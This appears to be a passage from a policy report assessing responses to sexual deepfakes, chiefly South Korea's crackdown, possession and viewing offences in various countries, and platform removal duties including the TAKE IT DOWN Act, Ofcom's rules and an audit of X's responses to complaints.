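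The monthly average in 2025 was the lowest since the scandal, but it was still more than twice that of 2023. Comparing 2025 with 2024 overstates the improvement, because 2024 included the months when the scandal prompted people to search for deepfakes and report them.

The regulator counts items, not people, so it may count one video posted on a hundred pages a hundred times. 백 and 박 give almost the same figures, including 23,107 for 2024, but describe them as the regulator's requests for removal or blocking.

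### Explaining the opposite movements

The police recorded far more deepfake offences in 2025 than in 2024, then fewer in 2026. The number of deepfakes the regulator received moved the opposite way, falling in 2025 and rising in 2026. At least one of these series must be a poor measure of the amount of abuse.

Deterrence could explain the fall in police figures in 2026, because the risk of being caught seems to have risen. In the first yearly campaign, the police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 deepfake offences on the wider definition, or 80%. This was a big improvement on 2023, when they suspended more than a third of their investigations. But if fewer people were making deepfakes, we would expect the regulator to receive fewer as well, unless other people were making more.

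Some of those other people may be outside South Korea. 백 and 박 cite a 2023 analysis by the security firm Security Hero, which found that 53% of the people in deepfake pornography online were South Korean. Many were presumably K-pop singers with fans around the world. A Korean law can deter a schoolboy in Seoul from faking a picture of a classmate, but it will have little effect on someone abroad making videos of a singer. Those videos still reach the Korean regulator when they appear on sites that Koreans use.

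As video generators become quicker and easier to use, each offender can make more, so the number of images could also rise while the number of offenders falls. The Star describes a 15-year-old who made 590 deepfake videos of celebrities and shared them through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. His case adds one person to the police count but could add hundreds of videos to the regulator's.

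Fading attention explains some of the changes, but not why the regulator's total rose again in 2026. It fits the fall in daily reports in autumn 2024, and perhaps the regulator's lower total in 2025, when the scandal had left the news and fewer people may have been looking for deepfakes to report. The political crisis cannot have caused the autumn decline, because reports had already dropped to about 4.4 a day before martial law.

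The regulator's count of deepfakes could rise by thousands without any change in the abuse if police sent it more of what they found, or labelled more of that material as deepfakes. Since the amendments of October 2024, the police have had to ask the regulator to remove child sexual exploitation material that they find. In the first yearly campaign they asked it to remove or block 36,135 illegal videos of all kinds, more than twice the number of deepfakes the regulator received in 2025. A new commission took over the regulator's work in autumn 2025, and a backlog from the changeover may have delayed some items until 2026.

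The most likely explanation is a mixture of causes. The police figures are some evidence that fewer Koreans were making deepfakes of people they knew in 2026, though a drop in reporting could produce the same figures. The regulator's figures are not evidence that fewer images were circulating. To separate the effects of better tools from those of changed referrals, researchers would need to know who sent each item to the regulator and how many items were copies.

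### Most suspects are young, but the share of adults has grown

By 25 September 2024, the police had arrested 387 suspects for deepfake crimes that year, of whom 324 (84%) were teenagers. By November, teenagers made up 463 of 573 suspects (81%). Their share was 62% in the first yearly campaign and 59% in the second.

The number of teenage suspects still nearly doubled, from 463 in the first eleven months of 2024 to 895 in the first yearly campaign. Over the same period, the number of adult suspects rose about fivefold, from 110 to roughly 540. The early cases came largely from schools. Later, the police could charge people for possessing deepfakes, and investigations into sellers identified adult customers.

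Longer prison sentences can do little to deter the youngest suspects. By November 2024, the suspects included 94 children aged 10 to 13, who are too young for criminal punishment in South Korea. The police officer quoted by Jung says many young suspects treated the images as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise they were committing a serious crime.

Suspects have an obvious reason to say this. 백 and 박 doubt that ignorance is the main problem, citing the education ministry's survey, in which students recognised that such acts were crimes and caused suffering. They want schools to spend less time defining the offence and more time teaching pupils to support victims and refuse to pass images on.

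The police may have been arresting fewer people for deepfakes recently. 조 (2026), in *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속*, reports 419 arrests from January to July 2026, or about 60 a month. In the first yearly campaign, the police made 1,438 arrests under the wider definition, or about 120 a month. But they announced the 419 arrests together with their use of deepfake-detection software, so that figure may leave out cases in which they did not use it.

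### Victims outside the police figures

In 2024 the national support centre helped 1,807 victims of deepfakes or other faked sexual images, more than three times the number of offences the police recorded. Many of these victims may never appear in police statistics, but the gap can't be used to count those who avoided the police, because some offences have several victims. Of those the centre helped, 97% were women or girls and 92% were under 30.

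*Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that 3,052 people aged 19 or under sought the centre's help in 2025, up from 111 in 2018. These figures cover all digital sex crimes, including secret filming and blackmail with real images. The centre also became better known and easier to reach over those years, which would have raised its intake even if the number of crimes had not grown.

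The centre's workload is even harder to interpret. It provided help more than 352,000 times in 2025, up from about 33,000 in 2018, but over 90% of these were requests to remove material, and one victim whose images keep reappearing can account for hundreds of requests.

A survey could avoid these problems, and the South Korean government runs one on sexual violence every three years. The 2025 round covered 10,151 people aged 19 to 64. Of these, 7.6% had ever experienced sexual violence through phones or online platforms, down from 9.8% in the 2022 round (Jung, 2026, *Digital sex crimes by intimate partners increase, report finds*).

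A fall in offending cannot explain much of the drop in the lifetime rate, because that rate still includes everyone targeted before 2022. A few older people left the survey's age range and some young adults entered it, but that would not remove more than a fifth of the victims. With about 10,000 respondents, chance is not a good explanation either. People probably understood or answered the questions differently in the two rounds.

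The survey did find a change in who committed image-based abuse. Among women who said sexual images of them, real or fabricated, had been made or shared without their consent, the share who named a former partner as the perpetrator rose from 13.8% to 42.5%. The share who named a boyfriend rose from 10.3% to 18.1%, and the share who named a husband rose from 6% to 13.4%. An official at the gender ministry said AI tools for making fake sexual images had played a significant role in the changes since 2022.

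That explanation may be right, but the results do not establish it. The survey question combined fabricated images with real ones, and partners have more opportunity than strangers to take real pictures. The shares may also be based on few answers, because only a small proportion of women in such a survey will have experienced this kind of abuse. A larger share for partners also does not mean that partners committed more of these crimes, since strangers may have committed fewer.

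A more basic problem with using the survey to test the crackdown is that it left out everyone under 19. Nearly half the people who sought the centre's help over faked images in 2024 were teenagers or younger children. The survey is more useful as a warning that police figures may undercount victims. Only 2.8% of women and 0.7% of men who had experienced sexual violence said they had gone to the police, and deepfake victims may be just as reluctant to do so.

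### A rough comparison with Japan

Japan's figures give some idea of what might have happened in South Korea without the crackdown. According to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026), Japanese police handled 123 cases of AI-made sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier. As in South Korea, many of the suspects were young. In 83 cases they were classmates or schoolmates of the victims, and 79 of the victims were in junior high school.

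If South Korea would otherwise have followed the same path, its deepfake offences would have roughly doubled in 2026. They fell by about a quarter instead, so on that assumption the crackdown looks very effective.

But there is little reason to think the two countries would have followed the same path. South Korea had its scandal in 2024, and publicity and a broader law had already raised its police figures for 2025. Japan may be at an earlier stage, in which victims and schools are only starting to report these cases. Japanese police also handled only 114 cases in all of 2025, while South Korean police recorded 1,603 offences in ten months, even though Japan has more than twice South Korea's population. Differences in the law and in police practice must account for much of that gap.

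The two counts also differ because Japan's includes only child victims, while South Korea's includes adults. The comparison is valid only if Japan took no equally strong measures. At most, the Japanese figures make it less likely that sexual deepfakes were simply becoming less popular among East Asian teenagers in 2026, since whatever reduced South Korea's count did not reduce Japan's.

South Korea's crackdown is therefore graded as enforcement activity only. The police solved more deepfake cases and arrested many more people than before. Recorded offences fell, but that could reflect a change in reporting, and the regulator's count has risen to a new high. The education ministry could collect better evidence by asking a large sample of students every year whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them in the past twelve months.

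## Making it a crime to create, possess or view the images

South Korea's crackdown relies on an unusually broad criminal law. Since October 2024, someone there can go to prison for making a sexual deepfake that nobody else sees, or for watching one made by someone else. Most other countries punish only people who share the images. A broader law lets police charge people for more acts, but it can deter private abuse only if offenders think the police might discover it.

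### What the Korean amendment changed

South Korea created the offence in 2020, in Article 14-2 of its sexual violence punishment act. According to 백 and 박, it covers anyone who edits, combines or processes images or recordings of a person, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. Under the original version, prosecutors also had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the result, so a man who made fake nudes of a colleague only for himself committed no offence under it.

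The amended article took effect on 16 October 2024.

| Conduct | Maximum or minimum sentence before | Sentence now |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years or a fine of 50 million won, if the maker intended to distribute | Up to 7 years or a fine of 50 million won, whatever the intent |
| Sharing | Up to 5 years or a fine of 50 million won | Up to 7 years or a fine of 50 million won |
| Sharing online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
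| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | No offence | Up to 3 years or a fine of 30 million won |

Fifty million won was about $36,000 at the time. The penalties are heavier if the victim is a minor, because the image then counts as child sexual exploitation material. Making it carries at least five years in prison, and possessing or viewing it at least one year, with no option of a fine.

The original article required proof of intent to distribute. That requirement often decided whether a defendant was guilty, and judges interpreted it strictly, according to Han Min-kyung's study of 124 judgments, as summarised by 백 and 박.

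The possession offence also applies to old files. In April, South Korea's Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) ruled on a man who had stored 195 sexual deepfakes on his phone in 2019 and 2020. The police seized the phone on 16 December 2024, two months after the amendment. An appeal court acquitted him of possessing the images because he had done nothing new with them since the law changed. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and sent the case back. It held that possession continues for as long as a person knowingly keeps an image under their control, so the courts could punish him for the two months after the amendment, but not for the years before.

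The article may still miss some AI images because it refers to editing or processing existing photographs, video or sound. 백 and 박 warn that it does not cover images generated without an original. An image model that has learned a woman's appearance can produce a new picture of her from a written description, without altering any photograph. A prosecutor could argue that training add-on weights on her photographs counts as processing them, but it is less certain that the article covers this than that it covers pasting her face onto another body.

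### What other countries cover

The table shows which acts each law covers when the victim is an adult.

| Law | Creating | Sharing | Possessing | Viewing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 14-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force since October 2024 |
| England and Wales, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and earlier law | Yes, and requesting | Yes | No | No | Creation offence in force since February 2026 |
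| Australia, federal act of 2024 | Only as an aggravating factor in sharing | Yes | No | No | In force since September 2024 |
| EU directive of 2024 on violence against women | Only if the maker then publishes | Yes, if serious harm is likely | No | No | Member states have until June 2027 to comply |
| Denmark, likeness proposal | No | Yes, as a civil claim | No | No | Planned start was March 2026; passage unconfirmed |
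| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Yes | No | No | Criminal provisions in force since May 2025 |
| US states | Some | Most | Mainly images of children | A few, for images of children | Varies |

The law in England and Wales comes closest to South Korea's. England and Wales make it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if the image is never made. The request offence could matter a good deal, because more than a fifth of the offenders in the Korean study of 152 judgments had asked someone else to make the images. But only magistrates' courts can try these offences, so the maximum sentence is measured in months, compared with seven years in South Korea.

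Australia's federal act punishes sharing a sexual deepfake with up to six years in prison, or seven if the person who shared it also made it. Some Australian states also punish making one. The EU directive sets a minimum that member states can exceed. Because the directive covers images made accessible to the public, a country could probably comply without punishing someone who sends a deepfake to one friend.

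Denmark's proposal would change copyright law to give people a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, voice and body. They could demand removal and compensation when someone published one. The proposal would do little about images that stay private.

The US federal offence covers publication and carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult. Texas went further in 2023 by making creation a crime. 백 and 박 give the maximum penalty there for creating a sexual deepfake of an adult as a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. Ding and colleagues point out that several states ban creation without clearly defining who the creator is. It could be the person who typed the request, the operator of the nudify service or the developer of the model, including one who releases open weights.

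### How often offenders are caught and what sentences they get

Kim, a researcher at the Korea Institute of Criminology and Justice, writes in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* that when Korean police suspended deepfake investigations before the crackdown, they nearly always did so because they could not locate the suspect. Of 144 cases in 2023, the police sent 71 to prosecutors and detained suspects in only two. Kim adds that some young victims give up on reporting when they learn that the police will normally inform their parents.

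By contrast, police solved 80% of deepfake offences in the campaign that ended in October 2025. Better police work probably explains much of the rise, but the new law could have raised the rate by itself. When police find a deepfake on someone's phone, they already have a suspect, so almost every possession case they record is solved.

We don't know how many people have been charged with possession or viewing alone. The police results announced in June 2026 counted people who bought, kept or viewed illegal sexual material together with those who made or shared it. The Supreme Court case wasn't about possession alone either, because the defendant was also charged with selling and sharing child sexual exploitation material.

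Few suspects are held in custody before trial. The Korea Herald reports that 5% of those arrested for deepfake offences in the first yearly campaign were detained (72 of 1,438). 뉴스토마토's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) gives a similar share for all online sexual violence in the first half of the second campaign (87 of 1,506).

Most defendants also avoided prison under the old law. Of the 129 in Han's study, 48.8% received a suspended sentence, which kept them out of prison unless they reoffended, and 22% went to prison. In official court figures for June 2020 to June 2024, 34 of 87 defendants received suspended sentences and 24 went to prison. Cho Hye-min's study of 152 judgments, also summarised by 백 and 박, found a similar share of suspended sentences (47.2%) but nearly twice Han's share of prison terms (42.8%).

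Gong (2024), in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, quotes a criminologist who thinks many judges see the damage from sexual deepfakes as less severe than that of physical sexual violence. A higher maximum sentence will not change much if judges continue to think so, because the old maximum of five years already allowed them to send far more of these defendants to prison.

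Young offenders rarely reach the criminal courts. Cho could identify only 15.9% of offenders in the judgments as teenagers, although teenagers made up between 61% and 76% of police suspects each year from 2021 to 2023. Judgments do not always give a defendant's age, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most teenage cases presumably end without charge or in juvenile proceedings, where a judge can order counselling, probation or time in a juvenile institution.

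Outside South Korea, the clearest example of enforcement involves sharing the images. In September 2025, an Australian court ordered a man to pay a penalty of A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of several well-known women, according to Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety*. This was a civil case under Australia's Online Safety Act and did not use the criminal offence created in 2024.

### The police officer who kept offending

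The case of a Seoul police officer detained in September 2026 shows how much these offences can cover and how they can fail to deter. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that the officer worked in the traffic division of a Seoul station. Police allege that he used AI apps to make more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew between March 2022 and July 2026. He joined the force in April 2024, so he was a serving officer for more than two of those years.

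The case began when an undercover investigator, after watching a Telegram room for several months, identified the officer as someone who appeared to be distributing deepfakes. The search warrant cited only three images. When the police examined his phone and other belongings in August, they found about 5,600 files, including some 2,600 deepfakes, 1,600 items of child sexual abuse material and 1,300 secretly filmed videos.

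Under the old law, prosecutors would have had to show that he meant to distribute each deepfake he had made, and they could not have charged him for merely keeping deepfakes of adults that others had made. Now they can use the whole collection against him. But the police found his private collection only because he shared some images in a room they were watching.

He also carried on for 21 months after the penalties rose, though as a police officer he should have known the law. According to 이데일리, which reported his indictment in October, before he joined the force prosecutors had suspended an indictment against him for a similar sexual offence, meaning they chose not to put him on trial. This may have taught him that the consequences were light.

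We can't tell from one man's case how many others the law deterred, because people who stopped or never started do not appear in police files.

### The case for possession offences, and the objections

Supporters of a possession offence can point out that it reaches people whom a law against sharing misses. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and keeps the results hasn't shared anything. A customer who pays for a deepfake of an acquaintance, like the 112 men whom the Korean police caught through a single seller, hasn't either. If customers risk prison, some will stop buying, and sellers will have less reason to make the images.

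Possession is also easier to prove than creation. To convict someone of making an image, prosecutors need evidence of who made it and perhaps when. A file on a phone is often enough to show possession, provided the owner knew what it was.

Private copies can also harm the people they depict. At South Korea's national support centre, fear that images would spread was the most common problem in 2024, accounting for 4,358 of 16,833 recorded harms. These figures cover all digital sex crimes, and 백 and 박 note that no separate offence corresponds to this fear. A possession offence at least lets the police act before a copy is shared.

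Critics reply that the police will rarely detect private possession, and the officer's case supports them. Police can trace buyers through payment records and messages, and undercover investigators can find members of chat rooms. Neither method works against someone who runs an open-weight model offline and tells nobody, so the offence is weakest in that case.

A second objection is that many offenders are children. The heaviest penalties apply to images of minors, and schoolboys typically target classmates. On paper, a 15-year-old who deliberately looks at a deepfake of a girl in his class faces at least one year in prison, while an adult who looks at a deepfake of a colleague might get a fine. Juvenile courts soften this in practice. Many of the victims are children too, and a school can respond more firmly when the law is clear, which is a good reason to have the offence but a weak reason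 for long sentences.

The law might also make people more aware that the crime is serious. The prime minister stressed the need for such awareness in October 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession*. But most pupils may already have known, since 89.4% of the 2,145 in the education ministry's survey the following month said that such acts were crimes that deserved punishment.

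The viewing offence could also catch people who did not seek out the images. In the same survey, 4.7% of pupils had seen a sexual deepfake. About half of those had come across one on an online community site, and roughly one in nine had seen one because a friend showed it to them on a phone. A requirement that the viewer acted knowingly should protect most of them, but it is hard to prove what someone expected to see when they opened a link. 백 and 박 also cite the legal scholar Jung Kyung-hwan, who wants the article to specify more precisely which images count and how to judge each person's intent when several people were involved with an image.

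Searches also raise privacy concerns, because investigators looking for one image can read everything else on a phone. In the officer's case, the search expanded from three images to thousands of files. Monash Lens describes a persistent tension in South Korea between surveillance and protection. A judge must approve a search warrant, and a defendant can challenge what the police seized. The man in the Supreme Court case argued that the evidence was not relevant to the warrant, and lost. These safeguards work best when the police already have evidence of a specific offence. A possession law would become much more intrusive if governments used it to justify scanning everyone's devices.

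The possession offence seems worth having to use against buyers and people already under investigation for sharing. The case for punishing viewing is weaker, because a viewing offence would add few offenders whom the police could not charge with buying or possessing the images, and it would catch more children and accidental viewers.

### Whether these laws deter

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a creation, possession or viewing offence on the number of sexual deepfakes. The ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues predates the Korean amendment, and the study of three deepfake sites by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concerned an American law on sharing. The Korean police credit tougher punishment for the fall in recorded offences in 2026, but the new offences arrived together with longer sentences, a police campaign and heavy publicity, and undercover powers followed within a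 few months. Even if abuse did fall, nobody could say how much was due to the ban on possession.

Criminologists studying other crimes generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. When the education ministry asked Korean pupils why the school deepfake cases had happened, 54.8% said offenders did it as a prank, 44.1% said offenders believed they would not be caught, and 38.2% said punishment was weak. The pupils were guessing at other people's motives, but their answers suggest that more undercover work would achieve more than raising the maximum sentence again.

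The evidence on South Korea's offences therefore covers only enforcement activity, and nobody has yet measured the effect of the creation offence in England and Wales. England offers a better chance of a proper test, because sharing was already a crime there when the ban on creation began. The new offence does not apply in Scotland, which has its own criminal law. Researchers could ask teenagers and young adults in both countries every year whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them. Restrictions on chatbots such as Grok would affect both countries alike, so a larger fall in England in the share who say yes would be fairly good evidence that the offence had worked, as long as Scotland did not pass a similar law in the meantime.

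## Getting images removed from platforms and search results

Convicting the person who made a sexual deepfake does not take it off the internet. To get it taken down, the woman it shows depends on the companies that host it or list it in search results. Since May 2026, the United States has required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Such rules probably get many images taken down sooner, but nobody has shown that they reduce the number of people targeted.

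### From a report to a blocked copy

The victim first has to find out that the image exists. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some women come across such an image in a casual search, while others hear about it from friends or strangers. The victim then looks for the site's reporting form, gives the image's web address and states that she did not consent to it.

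Next, the platform checks the victim's report. A moderator can easily see that a picture is sexual, but not whether the woman in it agreed to its publication or is the person who filed the report. If the moderator accepts the report, the platform deletes the image and may suspend the account that posted it.

Deleting one post leaves any copies in place, so the platform uses hash matching to find them by comparing image fingerprints. One common way to make a fingerprint is to shrink the picture to a small grid and record, as a string of digits, whether each square is lighter or darker than its neighbour. A resized copy produces nearly the same string, so software can compare every new upload with the stored strings and flag close matches.

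Victims can also make the fingerprint themselves with StopNCII, a tool run by the British charity SWGfL. It creates the fingerprint on the victim's device and sends it to participating platforms. SWGfL says the image itself never leaves the device.

The victim can also ask a search engine to stop listing the page, which matters most when the site's operator ignores her removal request. Google's form has an option for content that falsely shows someone in a sexual act, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. The image stays on the original site, but an employer who searches for her name is less likely to find it.

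### Duties and enforcement in three countries

The removal rules in the TAKE IT DOWN Act became binding on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces them. FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) explains that platforms must remove a reported image, real or AI-made, and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost them $53,088. The law requires only a reasonable effort to remove copies, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

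The Act mainly covers services whose primary purpose is to host users' content. It also covers sites that routinely publish intimate images without consent, but exempts broadband and email providers, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. A search engine does not fit this definition well, so the Act may not require Google to remove search results.

In the week before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The day after the deadline, it warned 12 nudify services that they appeared to have no process for removing images and told them to comply immediately or risk legal action. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a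 complaints website. As of early December, it did not appear to have fined any platform under the removal rules. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that advocates had predicted strong enforcement would require court cases.

Britain's Online Safety Act already required platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they knew about it. The regulator, Ofcom, then told many of them to start using hash matching by 30 September 2026. Platforms that choose another method must show that it works equally well. Ofcom can fine platforms that breach their duties up to 10% of their global revenue (Ofcom, 2026).

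The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April, adds the 48-hour limit. The Act also requires companies to prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that individuals can face criminal liability for not complying with an Ofcom decision about intimate images. Ofcom promised to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect the 48-hour limit, so platforms do not yet know in detail what it expects.

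Ofcom began checking compliance with the hash-matching rules in September. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it has not named. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that several services were adopting StopNCII and several had blocked visitors from the UK. These blocks make a British victim's acquaintances less likely to see an image, but people in other countries can still view it.

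In South Korea, the media regulator asks websites to remove sexual deepfakes. One of its officials told a forum in Seoul in August 2026 that overseas sites rarely comply and that the regulator has no practical way to compel them, Jung reports. Instead, it asks Korean internet providers to block access. The original stays online, and people can still reach or copy it through foreign servers and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites in many places. The regulator receives thousands of deepfakes each month, but that figure doesn't measure how many are deleted.

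South Korea also pays specialists to do much of the work that victims do elsewhere. At the national support centre, 23 women search the web and send deletion requests backed by threats of legal action. The Straits Times' *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026) reports that they took down 318,000 videos and photographs for 10,600 people in 2025, an average of 30 each. But that figure may be the number of removal requests rather than successful removals, because it is about 90% of the 352,000 times the centre provided help that year, and removal requests made up just over 90% of that help.

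### The audit of X

The best evidence on removal comes from an experiment that Qiwei and colleagues ran on X in 2024. They tested whether X responded differently to a copyright complaint than to a complaint under its own policy on non-consensual nudity. To avoid using pictures of real victims, they generated nude images of five women who did not exist, then checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that the images did not resemble real people. Ten new accounts each posted all five images, making 50 posts.

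The researchers reported half the posts under X's nudity policy and half under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that makes platforms remove copied works promptly. In both sets of reports, they said that the woman did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately.

| | Copyright complaints | Nudity complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
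| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions, because X removed all the reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other. Even if we treat the experiment as ten decisions, five of them removals, all five removals would fall among the copyright reports by chance only once in 252 times.

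The two forms also had different requirements: official identification for nudity complaints, and a street address and a legal declaration for copyright complaints. A real victim with a passport might have done better than an invented one, although X did not respond to the nudity complaints at all in three weeks. X also removed only the posts reported. In a preliminary test, a copyright complaint about one post did not lead X to remove an identical image, even from the same account.

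Copyright is still a poor tool for most victims. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman may have a claim if someone altered her selfie, but probably not if they used a picture taken by somebody else. X also sends the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the image, who may be her harasser. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the DMCA one of the most powerful tools for requesting removal, but points out that its purpose is to protect copyright holders.

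*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) reports the audit's lead author as saying that X responds to legal pressure rather than to its own policies. This supports the idea behind the TAKE IT DOWN Act but does not show that the Act works. Copyright owners have been suing over online copies for decades, so platforms have good reason to take their complaints seriously. Platforms may be less afraid of a new law that the FTC has barely begun to enforce.

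No one appears to have repeated the experiment since the American deadline. Indicator came closest when it checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. It found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's, and X had added an option that named the Act. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky seemed to accept reports only from people with an account. Indicator did not test whether anyone acted on the reports. Repeating the audit on X would show whether intimate-image complaints now lead to removal within 48 hours.

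### What helplines and fingerprint counts show

Organisations that report images on victims' behalf say they get much better results than the audit found for nudity complaints. Ireland's national hotline handled 862 reports of intimate image abuse in 2025 and got 96% of the publicly accessible content removed, according to Waterford News & Star's *Computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose by 325 per cent last year* (2026). Removal took between three minutes and 24 hours, according to Irish Examiner's *Reports of computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose 325% last year* (2026). SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* lists 20,841 images reported for removal in Britain and a removal rate of 94%.

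These rates cover real intimate pictures as well as deepfakes, and they probably overstate the chances that a victim who reports alone will get images removed. Helpline staff know whom to contact, and platforms may trust their reports more. The Irish rate also leaves out private content. Neither rate shows how many images later reappeared.

StopNCII was protecting two million images by around the end of 2025, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. The figure shows that many people use the service, but not how many uploads its fingerprints, or hashes, blocked. A fingerprint with no match may belong to an image that nobody tried to post, or to one circulating on sites that do not check. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse says the evidence suggests that hash matching detects such images effectively, but this does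 not measure how many fewer people saw them.

Google said in July 2024 that changes to its search ranking had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for sexual deepfakes of a named person. This is a more relevant measure because it concerns what people see. But Google was measuring its own product, and the figure does not cover people who went directly to a deepfake site or used another search engine.

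### Images that removal does not reach

A fingerprint identifies one picture, not the person in it. If a man makes a second deepfake of the same woman, the pose and background will differ, so its fingerprint will not match the first. Qiwei and colleagues add that people can also alter an existing image enough to avoid a match.

StopNCII is also weaker against deepfakes, because a victim needs a copy of the image to fingerprint it. If a woman still has an intimate photograph she sent a partner, she can fingerprint it before he shares it. But the victim of a deepfake often first gets a copy after it has spread, when a fingerprint can only limit further copying.

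Images in private chats are even harder to remove because victims usually cannot see what members of a closed group share. Indicator notes that many sexual deepfakes circulate there in messages that disappear. The hash-matching measure in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* applies to content that users communicate publicly, so it could cover a public channel in a messaging app but not a private conversation. Checking private messages would catch more images, but it would mean inspecting everyone's conversations.

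One South Korean woman said in an AFP article in The Straits Times that deepfakes of her had circulated in encrypted apps that the support centre could not search. The centre still paid for a trauma diagnosis that she could use as evidence in court. Its removal figures therefore don't measure all of its value to victims.

A regulator can see an image on a foreign site and may know who hosts it, but a fine is hard to collect because the operator has no staff or money in the country. Some sites also exist to publish sexual deepfakes and would lose their visitors if they removed them. Threatening a large social network with a penalty is more likely to work because the company wants to keep doing business in the country.

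### False reports and over-removal

Critics of the American law worry that people will use it to remove lawful material. A platform has two days to decide and risks a fine if it wrongly leaves an image online, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes an image in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this produces a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She is especially concerned about reports against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech. President Trump told Congress he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

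The TAKE IT DOWN Act also gives people whose posts are removed little recourse. It has no counter-notice process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Under copyright law, they can send a counter-notice, and the platform generally restores the material after about two weeks unless the complainant sues.

Supporters can point out that a valid request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a statement of the requester's good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The FTC also wants platforms to give each request a number and share updates with the person who made it. These steps make a request easier to trace later, but they do not prevent false requests.

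With hash matching, one wrongly listed fingerprint can block a lawful picture on every platform that uses the database. StopNCII never sees the image, so it cannot check that the image is intimate or that it shows the person who submitted the fingerprint. Software can also mistakenly match two different pictures. A platform that checked 100 million uploads a day with an error rate of one in a million would flag 100 innocent pictures daily. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* therefore recommends that staff check a larger share of matches when nobody has verified the fingerprints or when the software is set to catch as many images as possible.

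The objection is a good reason to add an appeal, but a weak reason to leave reported images online while moderators investigate. A wrongful removal can cost a sex worker income, but the platform can restore her picture, whereas it can't make viewers forget a deepfake. The copyright process would be a bad model for the appeal, because a victim would have to go to court to keep the image offline. A platform could instead keep the image hidden until a person has reviewed the appeal. It could also publish how often it reverses its decisions, to help show how common false reports are.

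Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X. If she is right, the law might have the least effect on X, which ignored every nudity complaint in the audit.

### Less time online does not mean fewer images

Faster removal can help even if the number of deepfakes rises. Suppose people post 1,000 images a month and each stays online for ten days, for a total of 10,000 days of exposure. If a law cuts that to two days per image, exposure falls to 2,000 days. If people then post 1,500 images a month, exposure rises to 3,000 days, which is still 70% lower than before the law.

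Views would probably fall by less than this, because most people see a post soon after it appears. Qiwei and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within 30 hours. The 48-hour limit starts only when the victim makes a valid request, so a platform can comply and still remove an image after most of its viewers have seen it. Blocking a known copy at upload is better because nobody sees that copy. Late removal still helps when the image would otherwise appear in searches for the victim's name for years.

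Fast removal might also discourage people who post deepfakes for attention or to humiliate someone publicly. It gives a man who keeps the images to himself or shares them in a private group little reason to stop. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of three deepfake sites found no general fall in activity after the House vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Because the study ended more than seven months before platforms had to comply, it cannot show whether the removal duty deters anyone.

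The evidence on the removal duties in all three countries is graded as enforcement activity only. The audit is strong evidence that X could remove intimate images within about a day when it chose to, but the test used copyright complaints about images of invented women, in posts that averaged eight views. Hash matching and search removal get the same grade because neither the StopNCII count nor Google's figure is accompanied by an independent measure of how many people saw the images before and after these measures were used.

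## Banning nudify tools and cutting off the services

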